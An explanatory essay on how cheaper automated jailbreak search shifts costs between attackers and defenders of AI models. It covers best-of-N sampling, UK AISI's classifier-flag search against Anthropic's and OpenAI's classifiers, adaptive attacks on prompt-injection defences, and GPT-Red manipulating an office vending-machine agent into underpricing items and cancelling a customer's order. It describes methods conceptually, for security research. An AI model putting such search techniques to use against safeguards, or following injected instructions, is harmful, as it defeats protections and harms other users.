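# How cheaper jailbreak search changes the economics of defending AI models

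## What a jailbreak costs the attacker and the defender

Companies that offer AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model to help anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model immune. Much of the practical argument is therefore about what a jailbreak costs.

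Skilled people used to find jailbreaks by hand, trying prompts until one worked. Software can now do much of the searching, and the computing bill can come to a few hundred dollars. Meanwhile, skilled human testers need longer than before to break the best-defended models. Which of these changes matters more depends on attackers' and defenders' other costs.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get answers to requests that the company blocks as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking. The required success rate varies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires success on a majority of the target questions, while *Introducing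 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires more than three quarters. Universal jailbreaks are valuable because they can be reused. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) described them as a recipe for harmful projects that take many exchanges with the model. Someone with only narrow jailbreaks would have to search again at each step of such a project.

### The layers around a hosted model

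A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Safeguards are all the measures the developer uses to keep harmful output from reaching those users. For Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Access controls limit who can use which capabilities. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal signals and block what looks harmful. Offline monitoring searches past traffic for patterns of misuse and can lead to a ban. In September 2026, OpenAI described a similar set of safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, with stricter treatment for accounts it considers higher risk.

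The classifiers often work in stages. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a classifier that used little compute screened every exchange and passed about a tenth of them to a more accurate one that used more. The first classifier could be quick to flag an exchange as harmful, since a flag led only to a closer check. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model answers instead.

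In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's responses and has no access to its weights or the classifiers' internal scores. Against a strong classifier, each attempt may reveal only whether the request got through, and learning anything from so little feedback takes many attempts.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all the outer layers of defense. Anyone can download the model and run it privately, and the developer cannot monitor or patch those copies.

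### What the attacker pays

An attacker who wants to automate the search for jailbreaks must first build a tool. The automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), took months of research and development. A researcher at a leading AI company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Building the tool is a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once. The marginal cost is what the attacker then pays for each further jailbreak.

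The most visible part of the marginal cost is the price of queries, which are individual requests to the model. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calculates the price of an attempt from the amount of text it uses and the developer's list rates, then estimates how much an attacker would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate depends on how common working jailbreaks are among the candidates and how different they are from one another. Ten versions of one idea leave a model less exposed than ten separate weaknesses, because the versions tend to work or fail together.

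Attackers also have to replace banned accounts. A long run of suspicious queries gets an account flagged and then banned, and opening a new one requires whatever payment details or identity checks the developer asks for. UK AISI did not have this problem because its accounts were exempt from bans.

Estimates of a jailbreak's cost can easily leave out skilled labor because it has no list price. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Four jailbreaks got the model to answer every target question in reasonable detail, and the people who found them reported working an average of 27 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $2,700, several times the cost of queries in some automated searches.

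The attacker must also find out whether the answers are correct, because getting around safeguards can make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, on which it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, while guessing among the four options would score 25%. They were worried by the gap between the two attacks because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less. For now, though, a novice may need an expert to check a jailbroken answer, and Anthropic's draft scoring scheme lowers the severity of a jailbreak for this reason.

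How much an attacker loses from errors in a jailbroken model's output depends on the crime. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages loses little if a tenth of them are nonsense. Someone following a laboratory procedure with one wrong step may fail completely, and may not learn why.

Finally, the attacker risks getting caught, with consequences ranging from losing an account to prosecution. This is the hardest of the attacker's costs to quantify.

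### What the defender pays

A developer's classifiers have to run on all traffic, so their cost grows with total usage, not with the number of attackers. Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the next generation about 1%. On a hypothetical computing budget of $1 billion a year, the added cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. Most of the saving came from the staged design and from reusing signals the main model already computes.

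Safeguards also block people who mean no harm. Each of these false positives leaves a user without an answer and loses the developer some goodwill. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the refusal rate on real traffic fell from 0.38% with the earlier classifiers to 0.05% with the new ones. On a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.05% would still be 50,000 refusals, most of them presumably of harmless requests. These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. False positives are harder to avoid in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, with a wider margin than at any earlier launch, and it acknowledged complaints from many users that the safeguards were too broad.

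Defense also takes time and staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, and internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. For biology, the company chose to launch with a very broad classifier and refine it later. It estimated that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

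One episode illustrates the remaining item, patches. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, 2026, after learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's tests showed that older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, but the developer lost more than two weeks of service, so a defender's loss from a jailbreak can be far larger than an attacker's gain.

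### When an attack pays

It is possible to put the attacker's side into one line. An attack pays when

*V* > *F* + *q* × *p* + *a* × *c* + *R*

where

- *V* is the expected dollar value of the jailbreak to the attacker, after allowing for wrong answers and the labour of checking them;
- *F* is the fixed cost, chiefly the skilled time that goes into building a search tool (or, in a search by hand, into the search itself);
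- *q* is the number of queries and *p* the price of each;
- *a* is the number of accounts and *c* the price of each;
- *R* is the expected penalty, meaning the probability of getting caught times the loss if that happens.

An attacker who finds *n* jailbreaks with the same tool can spread the fixed cost *F* over all of them, so the cost of each includes *F*/*n* instead of *F*.

Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 building the tool, an invented figure that might cover a few months of one specialist's pay. Each jailbreak then takes $330 of queries, which is what UK AISI spent on 660,000 queries in one of its attacks, or a twentieth of a cent per query. If accounts and penalties cost nothing, the first jailbreak costs $50,330 and each later one costs $330. If the price of a query falls tenfold, the first costs $50,033, a saving of about 0.6%, and each later one costs $33, a saving of 90%.

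| Jailbreaks found with one tool | Average cost with $330 of queries each | Average cost with $33 of queries each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,330 | $50,033 | 0.6% |
| 10 | $5,330 | $5,033 | 5.6% |
| 100 | $830 | $533 | 36% |
| 1,000 | $380 | $83 | 78% |

At the original price, the attacker would need about 150 jailbreaks before spending as much on queries as on the tool. Cheap queries therefore matter a great deal to an attacker who can keep using the tool, but very little to one who needs a single jailbreak. This could change if the tool stops working when the developer updates its safeguards, which keeps *n* small, or if the builder shares the tool, which leaves the next attacker with an *F* close to zero.

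Language models can also change the value of an attack. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar toy model for ordinary cybercrime, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the exploit. Criminals have generally had to choose between crude attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few rich targets, because tailoring an attack took human labour. Language models can do some of that tailoring. In one experiment, the researchers searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, while a language model cost roughly $60 to $100 and found over 600, with fewer false alarms.

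In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged that their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now", but they expected falling model prices to change that. Where safeguards keep criminals from getting this kind of help, a more capable model raises *V* even if breaking it costs the same as before.

The condition is crude, and it fails in some cases because it assumes that the attacker wants money. Carlini and colleagues restrict their own model to financially motivated groups, and list others who attack computers out of curiosity or ideology, to disrupt a service, to steal secrets or for a state. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. For a group like that, no sensible dollar figure belongs on the left-hand side. Its budget and supply of skilled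 people limit what it can do, so the better test is whether it can afford the right-hand side at all. Raising the price from $300 to $3,000 might deter a petty fraudster but make no difference to an ideologically motivated organisation with a few thousand dollars to spend.

The terms on the right also depend on each other. More queries lead to more flags, so the attacker needs more accounts and is more likely to get caught. An attacker who slows down to avoid notice needs more time. *V* depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere as well as on the jailbreak itself. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw at that time would have been very valuable to an attacker. The same output is worth nothing today because every scanner detects the flaw.

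### Older ideas from security economics

People in computer security have long judged a protection by comparing its work factor, the effort needed to get around it, with the resources of the likely attacker. The work factor can fall without any change to the protection if each attempt becomes easier. For example, a password of four letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possible values. That may be enough against a person typing guesses at a keyboard, but a machine that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in under half a second.

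Nobody can do this calculation for most protections, because attackers get in through a mistake the designers didn't account for, and it is very hard to predict how long finding one will take. Automated search makes jailbreaks somewhat more like passwords, because one can count the queries and multiply by their price, as FAR.AI does. The result holds only for attacks the tool can generate, so a person with a new idea may get in for less.

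The study of who bears the losses from poor security is more recent. Many people date it from Ross Anderson's December 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, as he recalled in a later retrospective, *Security Economics*. The paper argued that bad incentives explain insecurity at least as well as bad technology does. Its opening example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails.

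AI developers partly fit that description. If someone uses a jailbroken model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the damage, but false positives immediately annoy the developer's own customers, which pushes towards looser safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may give a developer a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered, since a written record of a known risk could help a plaintiff. In the Fable 5 suspension, however, a government's reaction made the developer bear the consequences within days.

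Anderson also gave a numerical argument for why attack is easier than defence. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which gives a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson's own figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his stated rates imply the lower numbers, which are worse for the defender. The argument holds only if the bugs are numerous and independent, and Anderson allowed that a single fix might remove a whole family of them. Whether jailbreaks meet these conditions is an open empirical question, which FAR.AI also raises when it asks whether ten working attacks are ten weaknesses or one.

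How much should a defender spend, then? Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, gave what is still the standard starting point. Let λ be the firm's loss from a breach, *t* the probability that someone attempts one, and *v* the probability that the attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. Writing *L* for *t*λ, the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars on protection lowers the attacker's chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), so the expected net benefit is

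[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar of protection reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one of their examples, the expected loss is $400,000 and the best amount is $100,000. In one of the two families, the best extra spending can be zero when something is extremely vulnerable, because each dollar buys so little protection.

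The 37% figure depends on the model's assumptions. It assumes that extra protection has no fixed cost, and if one of the model's conditions is relaxed, the best amount to spend can reach 100% of the expected loss. The model counts only the firm's own losses, so it leaves out Anderson's problem. It also holds *t* constant, whereas cheaper jailbreak search would presumably bring more attempts. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets. Their reasoning can help a developer decide how much to spend on preventing fraud, but it does not give an upper limit for spending to prevent an AI from helping with a biological weapon.

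### Three positions on who gains

People who accept all these costs still disagree about which will dominate. Some think cheap automated search favours attackers, because they pay for a tool once and then very little for each further jailbreak. Others think defenders are making jailbreaks more expensive, because better classifiers, monitoring and bans force attackers to use more skilled hours and accounts, which raises their costs faster than cheap queries lower them. Still others think the cost depends on the weakest available model, because an attacker who meets strong safeguards on one model can take the same request to another.

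## The case that cheap automated search favours attackers

Automated search arguably favours attackers because it replaces a scarce skill with computing time, which anyone with a payment card can buy. Before, someone who wanted a jailbreak needed one of the few people with a talent for finding them.

Safeguards also have to hold on every attempt, whereas an attacker can fail half a million times and still get what they wanted. Because a universal jailbreak can be reused, a $330 search comes to 33 cents a request over 1,000 harmful requests. The argument holds even if attacks aren't free, as long as one more attempt costs almost nothing and no developer can reduce its chance of success to zero.

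### How queries turn into successes

Suppose that each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability *p* and that attempts are independent of one another. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts | If 1 in 1,000 gets through | If 1 in 100,000 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
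| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 500,000 | practically 100% | 99.3% |

If a safeguard stops 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts and each query costs a twentieth of a cent, an attacker can make 500,000 attempts for $250, and at least one will almost always succeed. The average number of attempts needed is 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If queries become ten times cheaper, the developer has to make *p* ten times smaller to keep the attacker's average cost the same.

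Real attempts are not independent, and the departures from independence affect the success rate in different directions. For one thing, some requests are much harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests get through one time in ten, and the other half one time in 10,000. The average is about 5%, and putting that into the formula predicts success on 99% of the requests after 100 attempts each. The true figure is about 50%, because nearly all of the easy half get through but only about 1% of the hard half do. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how this kind of averaging turns exponential progress on each problem into a much slower power law across a whole set.

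Attempts can also repeat each other. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, sending that text a thousand times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repetition by dividing the number of distinct responses the attacker got by the number of attempts. A ratio near 1 means that the attempts differed. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in that paper's main experiments, but an attacker who relies on small variations of one idea may get a lower one.

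An attacker who studies each failure before trying again should do better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as the search goes on. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared refining earlier attempts with making independent ones, using the same attacking model and the same number of queries. Refining succeeded more often, and its advantage was clearest when the model was allowed many queries. The developer can also learn from the attempts, and ban the account or patch the weakness partway through the search.

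Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested how well repeated attempts could jailbreak the leading models of the time. Their program sent random variations of a harmful request until the model answered one. With up to 10,000 variations per request, it succeeded on 89% of 159 requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Sonnet once, in plain words, had worked on 0.6%. A run of 100 variations against GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on 50% of requests.

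Success grew with the number of attempts *N* in a regular way, roughly following

−log(success rate) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. This is a power law, under which each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Against Sonnet, success rose from 41% at 100 attempts to 78% at 10,000. A curve drawn through those two points reaches about 88% at 100,000, so the attacker would pay ten times as much for the last ten percentage points. Hughes and colleagues could use such curves to forecast success at large budgets from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 points.

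Those successes were worth less than a universal jailbreak. Resending a successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, and the researchers had counted an answer as harmful even if it was incomplete. An attacker who wants a reusable jailbreak must also pay to test whether it works reliably. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* lists this testing as a separate part of the price, because it is expensive even when a jailbreak that works once is easy to find. Still, repetition worked well with other techniques. Adding one known jailbreak method cut the number of attempts needed for 74% success against Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

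In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) of Harvard's Kempner Institute asked when slow growth of this kind becomes fast. With weak or no jailbreaking text in the prompt, the share of requests that still fail after the attacker draws *k* responses from the model shrinks polynomially, in proportion to *k*^(−*ν*). With stronger jailbreaking text, the share shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*ν*) × *e*^(−*μk*), and the exponential factor soon dominates.

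The difference is large in practice. Suppose 10% of requests still fail and the attacker wants to cut that to 1%. Under polynomial growth with *ν* = 0.5, the attacker needs a hundred times as many responses as they have already drawn. If the failing share instead halves with every 1,000 responses, the attacker needs about 3,300 more.

Which case applies depends on the requests the model handles most safely. If the model is almost perfectly safe on some of them, they continue to slow the rise in the attacker's success rate however long the attacker keeps sampling. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful answer, repeated sampling produces harmful answers to all of them fairly quickly. In the experiments of Halder and colleagues, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, moved into the exponential case under attack, while GPT-Turbo-4.5, the stronger model in that comparison,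 stayed close to polynomial. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but one strong model is weak evidence for a general rule.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both laws. Biroli tested small open-weight models, in some cases with 10,000 variations of each of 400 harmful prompts, and found no fixed power law. The exponent kept rising, from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli did see an exponential phase, but attributes it to the limited number of test prompts. Once attacks have succeeded on every prompt but the hardest, the curve describes only that prompt, and success on any single prompt grows exponentially. With more prompts in the set, the exponential phase starts later.

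If the exponent keeps rising, a developer who fits a power law to a small test will underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that their forecasts were too low for the models that proved easiest to break. Biroli did not test the largest models, so it is less clear whether any of this applies to them.

A jailbreak success rate that comes only from an automated grader could also be several times too high. When people checked a sample of responses from one of Biroli's models, they agreed that the answer was harmful in only 14% of the cases that one automated grader had marked as jailbreaks, compared with 79% for a stricter grader. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, reviewed flagged answers by hand.

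In all three accounts, success rises as the attacker makes more attempts, but the accounts differ on how much it costs to jailbreak the last few requests that the model still refuses. This cost may matter most, because developers guard the most dangerous requests most heavily.

### Two leading classifier systems for under $600

None of those experiments attacked the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to protect against biological misuse. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated attack that beat both. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from November 2025 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and against the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. The only information the attack used from each query was whether the classifier had flagged it.

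The researchers then tested the resulting jailbreaks on biological misuse questions they had not used in the search. They scored each answer by whether it contained specific technical details.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 660,000 | about 800,000 |
| Cost of queries | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
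| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The averages for Anthropic's system exclude empty replies. Basic extra prompting raised its average from 25.5% to 68% and its best-of-50 score to 80.4%.

This is the best single piece of evidence that cheap search favours attackers. The search used only a few questions, yet the jailbreaks worked on a wide range of others, so an attacker doesn't have to pay extra to make a jailbreak universal. According to UK AISI, Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme. Human testers had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's system and found only one fully universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that labour would cost $370,000.

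This comparison understates the cost of the automated attack, however, because the $330 covers only queries and the method took months to develop. One person working full time for three months at the same hourly rate would cost about $48,000, or roughly 145 times the query bill. Davies and colleagues also withheld some details of the attack. After watching experienced research engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper, they concluded that doing so takes substantial further research. UK AISI notes that Anthropic built its classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, who would struggle to carry out an attack like this.

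UK AISI also had the advantage of being exempt from bans. The search triggered many flags, so the developer would probably have banned an attacker using ordinary accounts during the search.

The program attacked only the classifier. The researchers got past the main model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found by hand. They consider this much the easier part, so it probably adds little to the cost for a skilled attacker, but a novice couldn't have got the same result just by paying for computing time. The researchers also didn't test classifiers whose verdicts vary a lot at random, which would give this kind of search noisier information.

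These limits mostly raise the fixed cost of an attack, and someone who thinks cheap search favours attackers can reply that an attacker pays it only once. UK AISI doesn't think a developer can fix the problem with a single patch, because the attack is a general procedure rather than one weakness. Both companies had at least six weeks' notice before publication and developed countermeasures. But the researchers think the central idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring similar ones, and each independent rediscovery reduces the value of secrecy.

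Fixed costs may also fall as attackers' tools improve. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts automated methods by what they keep for the next attack: prompts that worked, strategies, or whole attack algorithms. One patch may stop a saved prompt from working, but an attacker who kept the algorithm has less to rebuild because it can produce new prompts for the patched system.

The ban exemption is harder to answer because it affects the marginal cost. An attacker who loses accounts has to buy new ones in every search, however good the tool is. UK AISI itself recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries, and such monitoring could use flags like those from its search.

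### Defences that looked strong until someone adapted

UK AISI's targets were among the best-defended systems in the world, and attackers have done even better against other systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences from the research literature and commercial products. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

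The old and new numbers differ largely because of how the earlier researchers tested. Many used a fixed list of known attacks, some of which they had also consulted when designing the defence. Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt let through as little as 1% of attacks from one such list, but more than 95% from an attacker who adapted. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, another training method, failed every time. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.

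These results don't show what an attack would cost. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether the defences worked at all, not how much they cost to break. Their automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which the developer of a hosted model would normally hide. Most of the 12 defences were aimed at prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack another person's AI system. Jailbreaking uses some of the same techniques, but it involves a different attacker and victim.

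The study also suggests that computing has not fully replaced expertise. It included a competition in which more than 500 people collectively beat every defence they faced. In the subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, people succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues described the automated attacks then available as slow, expensive and routinely worse than experts. By contrast, they noted, simple and cheap algorithms had beaten the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could. In October 2025, attacks on language models still looked more like ordinary computer security, where people have the ideas and use software to help, than like attacks on image classifiers.

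By July 2026 that had changed in at least one setting. Wallace and colleagues gave scenarios from a human prompt-injection competition to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model with no special training for this task. The model did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write a single attack without testing it first, and better than them when it could practise against the target. GPT-Red, a version that OpenAI had trained specifically to attack other models, did best. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

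GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory. OpenAI let it practise on a simulation, then set it against an AI system that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red got the system to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

The result with ordinary GPT-5.5 may matter more to the attackers' case than the one with GPT-Red. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as one of the later training stages of a recent flagship model, far beyond a criminal's budget, but prompting an existing model to write attacks costs very little. Here automation replaced the human competitors' skill, the kind of scarce labour it was expected to replace.

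But OpenAI built GPT-Red for defence. It used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in a rerun of the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red then succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the original competition. These results are for prompt injection, although the training included some jailbreaks. They show that a developer can use the same automated search as attackers, with more computing power and better access to the target than any outsider has. In many of its exercises, GPT-Red received the target's full response and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, while UK AISI's search received only a yes or no.

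### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

If models can do an expert attacker's work, it matters which side has the stronger model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model and a target. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that the models would agree to attack. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none of which were used as attackers. In most tests, an attacker had up to 25 attempts at each harmful request.

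An attacking model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Scores in social-science subjects predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, and the researchers speculate that jailbreaking draws on the same skills as persuading people. But a given attacker's success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded its own.

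Panfilov and colleagues put both findings into one equation. They measure the capability gap *δ* as

*δ* = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), a standard way of stretching percentages so that the step from 98% to 99% counts for more than the step from 50% to 51%. Their median fit across targets is then

logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79

Putting some scores into the equation gives the predictions below. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%.

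| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 62% | 90% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% |

Attack success against a target fixed at 80% rises from 9% to 31% to 65% as the attacker improves. Stronger targets are safer against an attacker fixed at 62%, which makes frontier developers look well protected. But a model already in use stays about as capable as it was on release day, while attackers can switch to each new open-weight model as it appears. The researchers therefore advise developers to retest deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model comes out.

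The same equation predicts that human testers will succeed less and less often against future models, because their ability is roughly fixed. A developer could take that as good news, but it could equally mean that testers no longer find weaknesses that a stronger automated attacker would. In that case, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

Developers have one advantage over outside attackers, because they can remove the safeguards from their own best model and use it to attack the version they plan to release. The advantage lasts only until outsiders jailbreak a model that strong or an open-weight model catches up.

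The equation has limits. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than it predicted from their scores, apparently because Meta had trained them unusually heavily for safety. The four attack methods don't cover everything a person might try. A model trained specifically to attack could also be far more dangerous than its general test score suggests. OpenAI later showed this in prompt injection with GPT-Red, which it built from GPT-5.5.

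Other evidence suggests that a target's capability and its safety are not strongly linked. Davies, drawing on UK AISI's tests, reported that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and credited the improvements to engineering effort. The September review *SoK* (2026) likewise found that a model that reliably refuses plain harmful requests may still be easy to jailbreak. These findings need not contradict the pairings study, which counted how often machines succeeded within a few attempts, whereas UK AISI's testers kept going until they got through. But if Davies is right, developers can't count on models becoming safer as they become more capable, and have to pay for each improvement in safety.

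### A balance that has swung before

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sees the lead as shifting between attackers and defenders. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that early chatbots were trivial to jailbreak and that a single widely shared prompt could unlock almost any topic. Developers then added classifiers, hired testers and paid outsiders to report jailbreaks. By January 2026, Anthropic had reported a defence for which 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak.

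UK AISI's automated attack came a month later, and CNAS thinks it opened a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to discover. As evidence, CNAS cites a test in April 2026 in which UK AISI broke GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak in no more than six hours. For Claude Fable 5, the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. CNAS adds that defenders now often have to block harmless requests to keep up, so cheaper attacks can make a model less useful to ordinary customers even when no attack succeeds.

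CNAS offers no direct evidence that automated search produced those later jailbreaks, though the timing is consistent with it. UK AISI's testers are among the most experienced in the world, and the general public cannot buy six hours of their time. The episodes could reflect faster work by experts or weak spots in these particular safeguards, rather than a reduced need for expertise.

The balance also differs between developers at any given time. In July 2026, a month after the CNAS analysis, FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CNAS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.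 Judging by the July results, they would need to assess each model separately.

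## The case that defenders are raising the price

FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fits a second view, that developers who keep spending on safeguards make their models steadily more expensive to jailbreak. On this view, cheap search helps the developer at least as much as the attacker, because the developer can search before release and fix the jailbreaks it finds. Outsiders then have to find one that the developer's much larger search missed.

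Adam Gleave of FAR.AI has moved towards this view. Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Gleave is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst misuse, partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse have performed well and developers have several new ways to monitor a model's reasoning and internal states.

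### How long an expert needs

The most direct evidence is how long experts at the UK AI Security Institute take to break a model. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first took 10 minutes because an already public attack still worked, while the second took more than seven hours because the tester had to develop a new one. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

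At $100 an hour, the labour cost rose 42-fold, from about $17 to $700. $700 is still not much money, even if few attackers could hire such experienced testers at that rate.

UK AISI's published times for two newer models, both from tests of hacking safeguards, look like this beside the first pair:

| Model | Type of misuse | What the testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model of the pair | Biology | Universal jailbreak, using a public attack | 10 minutes |
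| Model released six months later | Biology | New universal jailbreak | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Hacking | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Hacking | Jailbreak for single exchanges | A few hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | Harmful multi-step use of software tools | About 2 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | Complete long attacks | Not achieved |

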